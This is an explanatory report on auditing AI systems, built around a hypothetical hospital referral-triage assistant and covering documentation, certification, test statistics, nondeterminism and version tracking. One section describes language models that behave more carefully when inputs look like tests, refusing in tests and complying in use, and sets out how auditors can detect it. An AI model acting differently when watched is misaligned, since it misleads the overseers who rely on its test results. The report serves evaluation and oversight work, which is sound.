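A document can show that someone had written down a design, policy or approval by a certain date, provided the auditor can trust the date and knows who wrote it. That is enough for some claims. For example, if the hospital claims that it adopted triage policy T-4, version 2, before 1 July 2026, the signed and dated policy is direct evidence, and a log of the assistant's flags would not be better evidence.

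Claims about what happened afterwards need more:

| Document | What it can establish | What the auditor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that a nurse reads every unflagged letter | The hospital had this rule on that date | Whether nurses read the letters |
| Manager's signed approval of version 3.2 | The manager signed | Whether the manager looked at the test results first, and whether the hospital then installed that version |
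| Supplier's signed test report | An engineer reported a rate of 96% | Whether the test gave that result, and for which version |
| Instructions that exclude handwritten letters | The supplier did not intend this use | Whether staff kept handwritten letters out |

An auditor can also find conflicts between documents without access to the system. Suppose the hospital's change form says version 3.2 went live on 28 June, but the supplier's delivery note says it shipped on 9 July. At least one date is wrong. If the delivery note is right, an older version handled the first letters of the quarter, and the hospital's claim about version 3.2 doesn't hold for the whole period it covers. The auditor can't tell from these two documents which is wrong, and so needs a third record, such as the installation log.

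An auditor must also check that they have the right version of a document, because organizations sometimes revise documents without announcing it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks, the rules by which a company decides whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Developers had changed the text of nine files but kept the same web address or version label, so two readers could hold different documents with the same name. In another case, Anthropic's changelog for its compliance framework described four versions, but the company had withdrawn the first three, so nobody outside it could check the changelog against them.

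Zhu also traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and compared the material changes with the developer's own account, where one existed. The accounts omitted 30% of these changes. The figure is 64% including changes that an account mentioned without making clear what was different or in which direction. These percentages are less certain than the count of nine replaced files because a language model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it, and no second person coded the texts independently.

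Audits often use a safety framework or a triage policy as their criteria, so an unannounced change to that document can alter the verdict. Auditors can guard against this by saving a dated copy of each document and its hash, a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters even one character.

### How complete is AI documentation?

Developers usually document an AI model in a model card, which briefly describes what the model does, how they tested it and its limitations. A system card is usually longer and should also cover the product built around the model.

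Widely used models are much more likely to have a card. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found cards for 66.4% of the about 3.03 million public models on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, including cards with no useful text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models. An auditor of a widely used model will therefore nearly always find a card, so its contents matter more than its existence.

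Model cards are strongest on technical matters. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards by category. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how well people can understand how the model reaches its outputs. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields in the documentation of 376 of their 500 models. Among these popular models, download counts did not predict how much a card contained about safety and governance, and the developer's identity was a better predictor.

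Test scores are also common, but cards rarely contain enough to judge them. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined 198 cards from the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models (existing models trained further for a particular purpose). Evaluation numbers appeared in 73% of the cards, but only three cards gave results from more than one training run. Training involves chance, so the same method can produce models of different quality. This variation matters little to a hospital that uses exactly the model described, but it matters more if the supplier retrains the assistant and keeps quoting the old score.

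The companies behind the best-known AI models vary widely in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each for whether a company discloses a particular item, such as the size of its training data. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of the scores. The average score was 40.69, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14. The 2024 average was 58, but the team had since introduced 55 new indicators and made several others stricter, which may explain some of the fall. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them.

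*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap among individual test results. The study grouped 101,955 published results for 5,816 models by model, benchmark (a standard test) and metric. Of the 50,461 entries, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test, such as the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. Some developers may have given the settings in places that the collection did not capture. Even so, an auditor who finds a score in a developer's document should expect to ask how the developer obtained it.

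Less documentation is available for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents, with 45 fields for each. There was no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields overall, and none for 135 of the 240 fields on safety and evaluation. Only four agents had their own system card. For the rest, developers offered documents about the underlying model or nothing.

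A model card does not adequately document an agent, because an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers may take "false assurance" from documents that cover only the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) similarly criticizes system cards, most of which leave out components such as access controls, logging and log retention.

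### Missing information and false information

These studies mostly measure what developers disclose, and a complete document can still be wrong. Under the transparency index, a company could earn the same point for publishing an inaccurate test score as for publishing an accurate one. Index scores can also rise without any change to the models. The average rose by 9.71 points after companies saw their first results and clarified or updated their disclosures.

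A gap in the documents does not show that something is wrong with the system. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they had found no public information and "None" where they had confirmed that a feature was absent. For 23 of the 30 agents they found nothing about third-party testing, but some of those developers may have commissioned tests and kept the results private. They asked all the companies for corrections and received substantive comments on only four agents. An auditor working under contract can demand missing documents, and so will have fewer gaps than the public record. The right record can contradict a false statement, but if a document never turns up and no other record fills the gap, the auditor cannot decide whether the claim is true.

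Many statements are too vague to be true or false. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, notes that model reports may describe a score as "above human average" without specifying which humans. Chae and colleagues found safety sections that warned of harmful content but did not explain how anyone had tested for it or what had gone wrong.

A legal duty to disclose does not guarantee useful detail. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all done so. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), Anthropic's account was the most detailed, while Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found more than 1,500 cards, discussions and change notes on Hugging Face that mentioned the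 EU AI Act. The cards mainly contained claims about compliance and who was responsible, rather than how anyone had achieved compliance. An auditor can do little with a sentence like "this model complies with the AI Act" except ask for the evidence behind it.

Researchers can find false statements only by comparing a document with something else, such as another organization's scores for the same model. Reuel and colleagues examined 181 groups of results, each containing scores from more than one organization for the same model and metric. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. These differences are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove that anyone reported a false number, because the organizations may have used different settings and the threshold doesn't account for chance variation.

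A documented score may be correct even if an auditor's first rerun fails to reproduce it, because the rerun may have left out a detail of the original setup. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes such a case from MTEB, a public ranking of models that turn text into numbers for searching and sorting. MTEB's maintainers used to rely on scores that developers reported in their model cards. They replaced these with a central collection of verified results and had trouble reproducing some of the reported scores. The BGE family of models had performed much worse in evaluations than its developers reported. The models expected a short prefix before each text, but the testing software did not support prefixes. Once the maintainers added that feature, they could reproduce the reported performance.

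### How an organization earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

A certificate comes from an outside firm whose auditors have looked at more than documents, so it should count for more than the supplier's description of itself. How much more depends on what those auditors examined. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, describes the process from the point of view of Schellman, a firm that sells these audits:

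1. **Stage 1** usually takes one or two days. The auditor reviews policies and other documents, considers the design of the management system and judges whether the organization is ready for the full audit.
2. **Stage 2** usually takes one to three weeks. Auditors interview staff, observe processes and collect evidence that the organization has put the system and its supporting controls into practice.
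3. **Certification** follows once the organization has dealt with any nonconformities, the points on which it fell short of the standard. The certificate is valid for three years.
4. **Surveillance audits** take place in the second and third years, 12 months apart. They are shorter and concentrate on clauses 8 to 10, which include operation and monitoring, plus a sample of the controls in Annex A.
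5. **Recertification** requires another full audit in the fourth year.

Auditors who have a few weeks for a whole organization can't read every record, so they have to sample. Suppose the triage supplier changed its software 40 times in a year and its staff skipped the required test for four of those changes. An auditor who asks for the test records of five changes chosen at random has about a 57% chance of picking none of the four, in which case the supplier could pass the check. A larger sample would reduce that chance but take more time.

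Audit time therefore matters, and certification firms are not entirely free to choose it. They follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI (ISO, 2025). ISO/IEC 42006 includes a mandatory annex on audit time, with worked examples as guidance (ISO, 2025). A firm that wants to win a client with a very short, cheap audit has to take those rules into account.

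ISO/IEC 42006 also sets generic and specific requirements for technical competence and covers how the people involved demonstrate their knowledge and experience. These provisions are needed because an experienced information security auditor may not recognize a poor test of a language model. Other clauses cover conflicts of interest, organizations with several sites, and the suspension or narrowing of certificates.

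An accreditation body checks the certification firm itself. It reviews the firm's procedures and the competence of its audit teams, and watches it carry out an audit. According to Sigman, it repeats this process every year. Some certificates are unaccredited, and one organization claimed to hold a certificate before the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 came out. An auditor who receives a certificate should therefore find out who accredited the firm that issued it.

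### What the certificate supports

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that an organization's management system met the standard at the time of the audit. It does not certify the outputs of any product. Product certification falls under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, and ISO notes that product certification schemes can incorporate ISO/IEC 42006.

Suppose the triage supplier's procedure requires staff to test every release on 2,000 letters and pass it only if it catches at least 85% of the urgent ones. Version 3.2 catches 88%, an engineer signs the report, and a manager approves the release. The certification auditors inspect these records and correctly conclude that staff followed the procedure. The supplier deserves its certificate, but the 88% result gives the hospital little reason to expect 95%. The certificate would also cover only the supplier's processes, so it would not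 show whether the hospital's nurses read the unflagged letters.

Companies may offer certificates where customers would want test results. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms for building agents mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, lists compliance certifications for its Breeze agents and reports a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. It gives neither the method nor the results, so customers can't tell whether the agents withstood the test.

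The strongest argument for certificates is that they make other evidence available. An organization with consistent processes tests each release the same way, files the results in the same place and knows who is responsible for them, so an auditor spends less time searching and can compare releases. A test report the supplier produces for every release is also more credible than one an engineer put together after the auditor asked for it.

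This argument has limits, because the auditor needs evidence that the controls worked during the period in question. The certification firm may have last visited in February, and its sample may not have included the control on testing. For a claim about July to September, the hospital's auditor can use the certificate to find out which controls should exist and where to look for their records, but still has to examine those records.

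Certificates would carry more weight if certified organizations' systems were shown to make fewer mistakes. A fair study would run products from certified and uncertified suppliers on the same letters. It would also have to account for the possibility that well-run companies are more likely to seek certification. Neither ISO nor Sigman offers such a comparison. ISO promises greater trust and more consistent audits, and Sigman also promises better risk management and a competitive advantage.

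Research on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which many AI companies have signed, gives some reason for caution about certificates. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found that signatories' documentation scored only marginally higher than that of other organizations. Their lead was mostly in information for users, such as licensing and intended use, rather than in the subjects the rules mainly target, such as training data. Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern. Neither finding settles how much a certificate is worth as evidence, because signing a code is much easier than passing an audit and both studies measured documentation, not performance. But *MÖVE* advises buyers not to treat a signature as a sign of thorough documentation, and a buyer would be wise to examine the evidence behind a certificate too.

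For the triage assistant, the auditor could read the certificate's scope and dates, then ask the supplier for the test log of version 3.2. A certified supplier should be able to find the log quickly. If the supplier can't, the auditor has reason to give its other internal records less weight too.

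## Test results as evidence of behavior under stated conditions

Suppose the supplier does find the test log for version 3.2. It covers the 2,000 letters from other hospitals on which the declared 96% is based. Specialists judged 200 of the letters urgent, and the assistant flagged 192 of those. The log may not be enough for an auditor to conclude that the assistant flags at least 95% of urgent letters of this kind. Even a sound test would not establish whether the hospital's claim about July to September is true, but the auditor could use the results to judge what to expect and which letters to examine closely.

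### What a test report has to fix

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft guide to tests that give a language model a fixed set of inputs and score its outputs automatically. NIST published the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Using the guide is voluntary. *Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and addresses outside evaluators. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

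AI 800-2 has three parts, on choosing objectives and tests, on running the tests, and on analyzing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the individual practices, which include documenting the settings, quantifying uncertainty and qualifying the claims in the report. Applied to the triage test, they suggest that the supplier should fix five things before anyone sees a result:

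- The system and its settings: version 3.2, its instructions, the threshold for raising a flag, and the software that converts scanned letters to text.
- The inputs and how the supplier sampled them, such as every letter that three named hospitals received in March, with a reason for each letter left out.
- The scoring rule: who decides which letters are urgent, what happens when two specialists disagree, and whether an unreadable letter counts as a miss.
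- The number of times the assistant processes each letter, and how the supplier combines the results.
- The pass threshold, and whether it applies to the observed rate or to the lower end of a margin of error.

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to change a test after seeing early outputs, such as a scoring rule that doesn't cover some type of answer. The International Network accepts this if the evaluators document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. An auditor should also ask whether the supplier then ran the final test on new letters. If the supplier's staff adjusted the threshold until the assistant did well on these 200 letters, the 96% is partly a result of those adjustments.

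The supplier should keep every output as well as the score. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) report that an automatic scorer gave 8.0% to a small model and 8.8% to a larger one. They later found that the scorer had accepted false matches, but they could not rescore the answers because their organization had not kept the outputs. They now treat the two figures as historical measurements and draw no conclusion about whether the larger model was better.

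### How many urgent letters are enough?

The detection rate depends only on the 200 urgent letters among the 2,000 tested. If the supplier had drawn a different 200, the assistant might have flagged 188 or 196 of them. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples.

The simplest method gives 96% plus or minus 2.7 points, but it works badly near 100%. (If the assistant had flagged all 200, the margin would be zero.) The Wilson interval behaves better. For an observed rate *p* in *n* independent cases, its limits are

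(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.96 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 92.3% to 98.0%. The true rate could plausibly be 93%, so the test does not establish a documented 95%. It doesn't contradict it either.

An auditor can work out in advance which results would settle the claim. With 200 urgent letters, the whole confidence interval lies at or above 95% only if the assistant flags at least 197, and below 95% only if it flags 183 or fewer. Any result from 184 to 196 leaves the claim undecided. The supplier has to set its exclusions before the test, because removing even a few letters afterward can change the conclusion. If its staff looked at the eight missed letters and removed five as illegible, the result would change from 192 of 200 to 192 of 195. The lower limit would then be 95.6%,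 and the claim would appear to be supported.

An assistant with a true rate of 94% would pass about one time in three under the simpler rule that suppliers may prefer, which requires it to flag 95% of the test letters. Under the stricter rule, an assistant with a true rate of 97% would flag the required 197 only about 15% of the time. A larger test reduces both errors. At an observed rate of 96%, the supplier would need about 1,800 urgent letters (1,752 flagged out of 1,825) to bring the lower limit up to 95%. If the auditor only wants to know whether the rate is too low, a one-sided 95% limit is reasonable, and about 1,300 letters would be enough.

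A supplier may struggle to find a hospital that can provide 1,800 urgent letters with specialists' judgments. It can pool letters from more hospitals, test for longer, or document a lower figure. Its existing test supports "at least 92%", which a hospital may find good enough.

Some claims concern failures that should almost never happen, such as attaching a flag to the wrong patient's record. If a system fails at rate *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If the auditor sees no failures and *n* is large enough that this chance is below 5%, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below *q*.

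| Trials with no failures | The failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a system passes every trial, three divided by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate under the tested conditions. That limit never reaches zero, so no number of trials can establish that the system never fails. One failure in 299 trials would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

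These calculations assume the cases are independent, but referral letters often aren't. A practice may use the same template for every referral, and an assistant that misreads one of its letters is more likely to misread the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation within a group. Suppose the 200 urgent letters came from 20 practices, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 1.9, so the 200 letters carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 90.4% to 98.4%, and the supplier would need about 3,500 letters instead of 1,800. Two letters from each of 100 practices would have carried about as much information as 182 independent ones. The report should show which practice sent each letter so the auditor can check the grouping.

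Whether a test result needs an interval depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3 from February 2026, separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The intervals for the wider set are larger because they also account for the choice of questions. NIST analyzed 22 language models on three tests and found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on a test's own questions but not on the wider set. The hospital's claim covers only one quarter's letters, so if specialists read every one, its 97% needs no interval. The supplier's claim about future customers is about the wider set, so it needs the larger interval.

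### Why the same letter can produce different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output, but in practice the output often varies.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero. He sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

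Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The differences are tiny, but when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks higher. Every later token is then based on different preceding text. The system might therefore flag a borderline referral letter at a quiet time but not on a busy Monday morning, even though nobody changed the software.

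He replaced the relevant operations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change slows processing. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work to offer deterministic output in SGLang, another program for running language models. The figure of 80 comes from one model and one request, so it doesn't predict how much the triage assistant would vary, but it shows that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee repeatable output.

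Variation in wording matters less to an auditor than variation in scores. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15% between the best and worst of the ten runs, and no model had repeatable accuracy on every task. The models' answers were much more stable than their wording. On a task about humorous edits of band and movie names, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but it did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any question. Longer outputs varied more, so an assistant that returns only "urgent" or "not urgent" should be more stable than one that first writes a paragraph of reasoning.

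These models are old now, and an overall score can stay steady even when individual results vary between runs. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5, whose temperature users could not set, three times on the same task. About 96% of the results were valid in each run. The number of valid results was the same in every run for 33 of the 43 items and varied for the other ten.

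It matters a great deal to the hospital which cases change between runs. Suppose one version of the assistant misses the same eight urgent letters every time, all of them scans. Another version has 40 difficult letters and misses each of them one time in five. Both average 96%. If the hospital uses the first version, a nurse can read every scan. With the second, the hospital can process each letter three times and treat it as urgent if any run flags it. This would cut the expected misses from eight to about 0.3 if the runs are independent, but it would also produce more false alarms. Researchers at Princeton University make this distinction for AI agents, and NIST found a similar contrast between two tasks on which models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. The pattern was reversed when they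 judged whether arguments were logically valid.

A single run cannot separate the two versions. For the version with 40 difficult letters, one run could easily score anywhere from 93.5% to 98.5%. A supplier that ran the test ten times and reported only the best result would have about a one in four chance of reaching 197 out of 200, the score that appears to establish 95%. An auditor should therefore ask for the results of every run, including those the supplier abandoned.

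The AI 800-2 draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University researchers, who used five runs per task in a study of 14 models, want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They are right for claims that a system handles a given case dependably, because one run cannot show that. For a claim about an average rate, testing new letters usually adds more information than repeating runs on the same ones. Five runs of 200 letters produce 1,000 results, but if results for the same letter have a correlation of 0.8, those 1,000 results provide only about as much information as 238 independent cases.

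### When an auditor can demand an identical output

Some parts of the process should give the same result every time. If the auditor reruns the supplier's scoring program on the saved flags and the specialists' saved judgments, it has to return 192 out of 200. A fixed rule that raises a flag whenever a stored score exceeds 0.7 has to raise the same flags. The auditor can also hold the assistant to this standard if the supplier claims that it runs deterministically. The rerun must then use the same model, settings, hardware and software, since another chip or software version may produce different values even if repeated runs on one machine agree, as Thinking Machines Lab notes. Under those conditions, even one mismatch needs an explanation.

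When a model runs on a shared server and nobody controls how requests are batched, the auditor should agree with the supplier on a number of runs and an acceptable range, then compare the distribution of results with the documented rate. The auditor should not require identical output. If the claim is about flags, the auditor should compare the flags and ignore differences in wording.

A distribution can also help with a single disputed letter. Suppose the hospital's log shows that the assistant did not flag a letter on 12 August, and the doctor who sent it suspects the log is wrong. The auditor resubmits the letter 50 times. If five of the runs miss it, the log entry is quite plausible. If all 50 flag it, the chance of a miss is below about 6%, at 95% confidence. That alone would not contradict the log, but it gives the auditor reason to check whether the settings or the scanned text were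 different in August.

Repeatability is also not evidence of accuracy. A fully deterministic assistant that fails to identify a stroke patient from a letter will make the same error every time it processes that letter.

### Whether the test measures what the claim is about

A test can be large, repeatable and honestly reported but still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language model benchmarks, advises developers to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". Developers often measure a proxy instead, something easier to count that usually goes along with the phenomenon. To avoid paying specialists, the triage supplier might count a letter as urgent if the hospital admitted the patient within two weeks. That would include patients admitted for planned surgery and exclude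 urgent patients who were treated without being admitted. An assistant could score 96% on this test by predicting admissions rather than urgency.

Zhao uses his group's own benchmark, CatchBench, to show how a score can mislead. Part of the benchmark tests methods for spotting AI agents with more permissions than their task needs, using 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it. One method combines five rules based on guidance from OWASP, a software security organization. For comparison, Zhao includes a trivial rule that flags every configuration.

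| Source | Flag everything | Combined OWASP rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | 0.154 | 0.411 | +0.257 |
| CrewAI | 0.388 | 0.448 | +0.060 |
| SWE-agent | 0.574 | 0.570 | −0.004 |
| MCP | 0.654 | 0.644 | −0.010 |
| InjecAgent | 0.750 | 0.961 | +0.211 |
| Synthetic | 0.763 | 0.842 | +0.079 |
| All sources pooled | 0.601 | 0.654 | +0.053 |

The pooled score is 0.654, but the individual scores range from 0.411 to 0.961, and the trivial rule reaches 0.601 by flagging every configuration. The trivial rule's score depends only on how common the problem is. If a share *s* of the configurations have too many permissions, its F1 is 2*s*/(1 + *s*), so its scores imply shares from about 8% for n8n to 62% for the synthetic source. The OWASP rules score lowest on n8n, but they also improve most on the trivial rule there. On MCP they score 0.644, slightly below the trivial rule.

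Even the 0.961 on InjecAgent is suspect, because a rule that looks only at the order in which a configuration declares its contents scores 1.000 on that source. That order reflects how someone assembled the data and wouldn't help with a new agent. Zhao reran the benchmark and got the same output byte for byte, so the numbers are repeatable, but he doesn't take them as evidence that the rules would work in a new deployment. For the triage test, the auditor should similarly ask for results by hospital and type of letter, alongside the score of a trivial rule, such as flagging every letter that contains the word "urgent".

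A model may also score well because it saw the test questions in training, and it may do worse on new ones. Suppose 50 of the 200 urgent letters were in the assistant's training data, and it flagged all 50. It flagged 142 of the other 150, or 94.7%, which is below the documented 95%. Keeping test items private reduces this risk. According to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation does this by grading models on exclusive data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has cautioned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks. An easier solution for the hospital is to test the assistant on letters that arrived after the supplier finished version 3.2, since they cannot have been in that version's training data.

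Results may also fail to carry over because the letters in use differ from those in the test, which is why MEASURE 2.3 of the NIST framework specifies test conditions similar to those in use. An auditor who knows how the letters differ can try to correct for it, but the correction is less precise when a subgroup is small. Suppose ten of the supplier's 200 urgent letters were scans, and the assistant flagged seven of them, along with 185 of the 190 typed letters. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. At a hospital where 30% of urgent letters are scans, the overall rate could therefore be from roughly 80% to 95%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the typed letters. It would be sensible to test more scans to narrow this range.

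The people around the system also differ between test and use. A test of the assistant alone cannot show whether nurses who work with it catch more urgent patients than nurses who don't. Showing that requires an uplift study, which compares people with and without the AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft guide to such studies, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

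Finally, the scoring can be wrong. Many evaluators use a language model to grade another model's outputs because specialists are slow and expensive. The International Network advises them to check the automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The danger is greatest when the grader and the system make the same mistakes. Suppose the assistant actually flags 184 of 200 urgent letters, or 92%, and the supplier uses a similar model to decide which letters are urgent. If that model labels ten of the 16 letters the assistant missed as routine, they drop out of the calculation, and the measured rate rises to 184 of 190, or 96.8%. The auditor can discover this only if specialists also read a sample of the letters that both models labeled routine.

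Answer keys written by people contain errors too. Researchers at Princeton University found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. The errors made agents look overconfident, because an agent could solve a task correctly, be sure of its answer, and still be marked wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents predicted their own success more accurately. So when the assistant disagrees with the specialists about a letter, another specialist should review the letter without knowing which answer came from the assistant. The review should also cover some letters on which the assistant and the specialists agreed, because correcting only the apparent misses would push the score up.

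### Models that behave differently in a test

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a particular set of tests. This claim assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the tests, which some language models do not. Test inputs often have recognizable features, such as invented names, unusually tidy instructions or dilemmas that rarely arise in ordinary work, and a model may behave more carefully in response. Adding test cases does not correct for this, because every case has the same flaw.

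The problem is most serious in tests of whether a model will do something harmful, where the model may refuse in the test and comply in use. It is less obvious for an assistant that sorts referral letters, but an auditor can check for it. Suppose the auditor submits 200 urgent letters in a batch labeled as a test, and later sends the same letters through the ordinary channel, mixed in with the day's referrals. The assistant flags 192 in the test batch and 182 in ordinary traffic. It flags 180 letters both times, 12 only in the test batch and two only in ordinary traffic. If the setting made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to two would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

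The auditor would still have to find out why. The assistant may respond to the test label, or the ordinary channel may compress scans, making them harder to read. Either way, the 96% from the batch would be a poor guide to how the assistant treats patients. The hospital would also have to mark the planted letters in records the assistant can't see, so that nurses don't try to contact patients who don't exist.

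## Proof that the system tested is the system in use

A sound test of the triage assistant is useful to the hospital's auditor only if the supplier tested the same assistant that read the patients' letters. The tested assistant and the one in use may both be labeled "version 3.2" and still differ, because a release number may cover only the supplier's own code. Many AI products send text to a language model that another company runs, and that company can change the model without telling anyone.

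*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company that rents out a model can save money unnoticed. It can answer with a smaller or older model, or store the model's weights (its internal values) with fewer digits (quantization). It can also drop the earlier part of a long text, change the hidden instructions, allow less reasoning, or return a saved answer to a similar request. Song is concerned with cheating, but honest maintenance affects an auditor's evidence in the same way. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that rent out models and found that only two disclosed optimizations that alter a model's outputs.

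### What identifies a version

One of the claims that Zhao analyzes is "The deployed agent is the one we documented." To support it, the record of each run has to identify the model, the descriptions of its tools, and every control around it, such as an approval step. Song's scheme for verifying a rented model also fixes the number format, the hidden instructions, the templates that turn a request into model input, and the rules for choosing words and stopping. For the triage assistant, these lists suggest at least six identifiers:

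| Component | What to record | A change that could leave the label "version 3.2" in place |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights; number format | The company that runs the model replaces or quantizes it |
| System prompt (standing instructions the model receives with every letter) | Hash of the full text and templates | An engineer adds a sentence |
| Tools | Version of each tool, including the software that reads scans | An update makes faint handwriting unreadable |
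| Filters and thresholds | Hash of the settings file | The threshold for a flag goes from 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Retrieval index (documents the software searches for passages to show the model) | Hash of a dated copy | Someone adds a new guideline on chest pain |
| Provider settings | Temperature, length limits, reasoning budget, caching, serving software | The company shortens the model's reasoning at busy times |

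The supplier can put all of these in one file. The test report and each log entry then have to include only that file's hash, and the auditor checks whether the hashes match. The model is often the weak point. If the company that runs it won't disclose a hash of the weights, the supplier can record only the name and date the company gives. Song points out that even a signed receipt from that company is a statement by the party under suspicion.

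### When two versions count as the same system

The law does not require an exact match between the system tested and the system in use. Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment.

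Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act has a workable rule for one system over time but none for two systems at the same time. Nothing in it settles whether the assistants at two hospitals are the same system, and so whether test results from one apply to the other. He proposes comparing three things:

1. **Intended purpose:** what the system is for, in which setting and under which conditions.
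2. **Trustworthiness profile:** the requirements that define proper functioning, including the metrics, test methods and pass thresholds.
3. **Trustworthiness level:** how well the system meets those requirements at the time of the comparison.

If a system differs from another on any of the three criteria, evidence about one does not carry over to the other. Ferrario applies the same criteria to a single system over time. In his example, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients, and an outbreak changes the mix of people arriving. The provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that nothing important has changed. By Ferrario's criteria, it is probably a new system because the constraints and explanations altered its profile, unless the provider had planned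 for them.

The third criterion is hard to apply. Measured accuracy always fluctuates, so requiring identical levels would make every system count as new each week. Ferrario therefore suggests combining accuracy, safety and other qualities into a single score with a few broad bands, and considering reassessment only when the score falls into a lower band. But a sample of 200 urgent letters is often too small for an auditor to tell which side of a boundary the assistant is on. A combined score could also hide a rise in missed patients, which the hospital cares about, if better explanations offset it.

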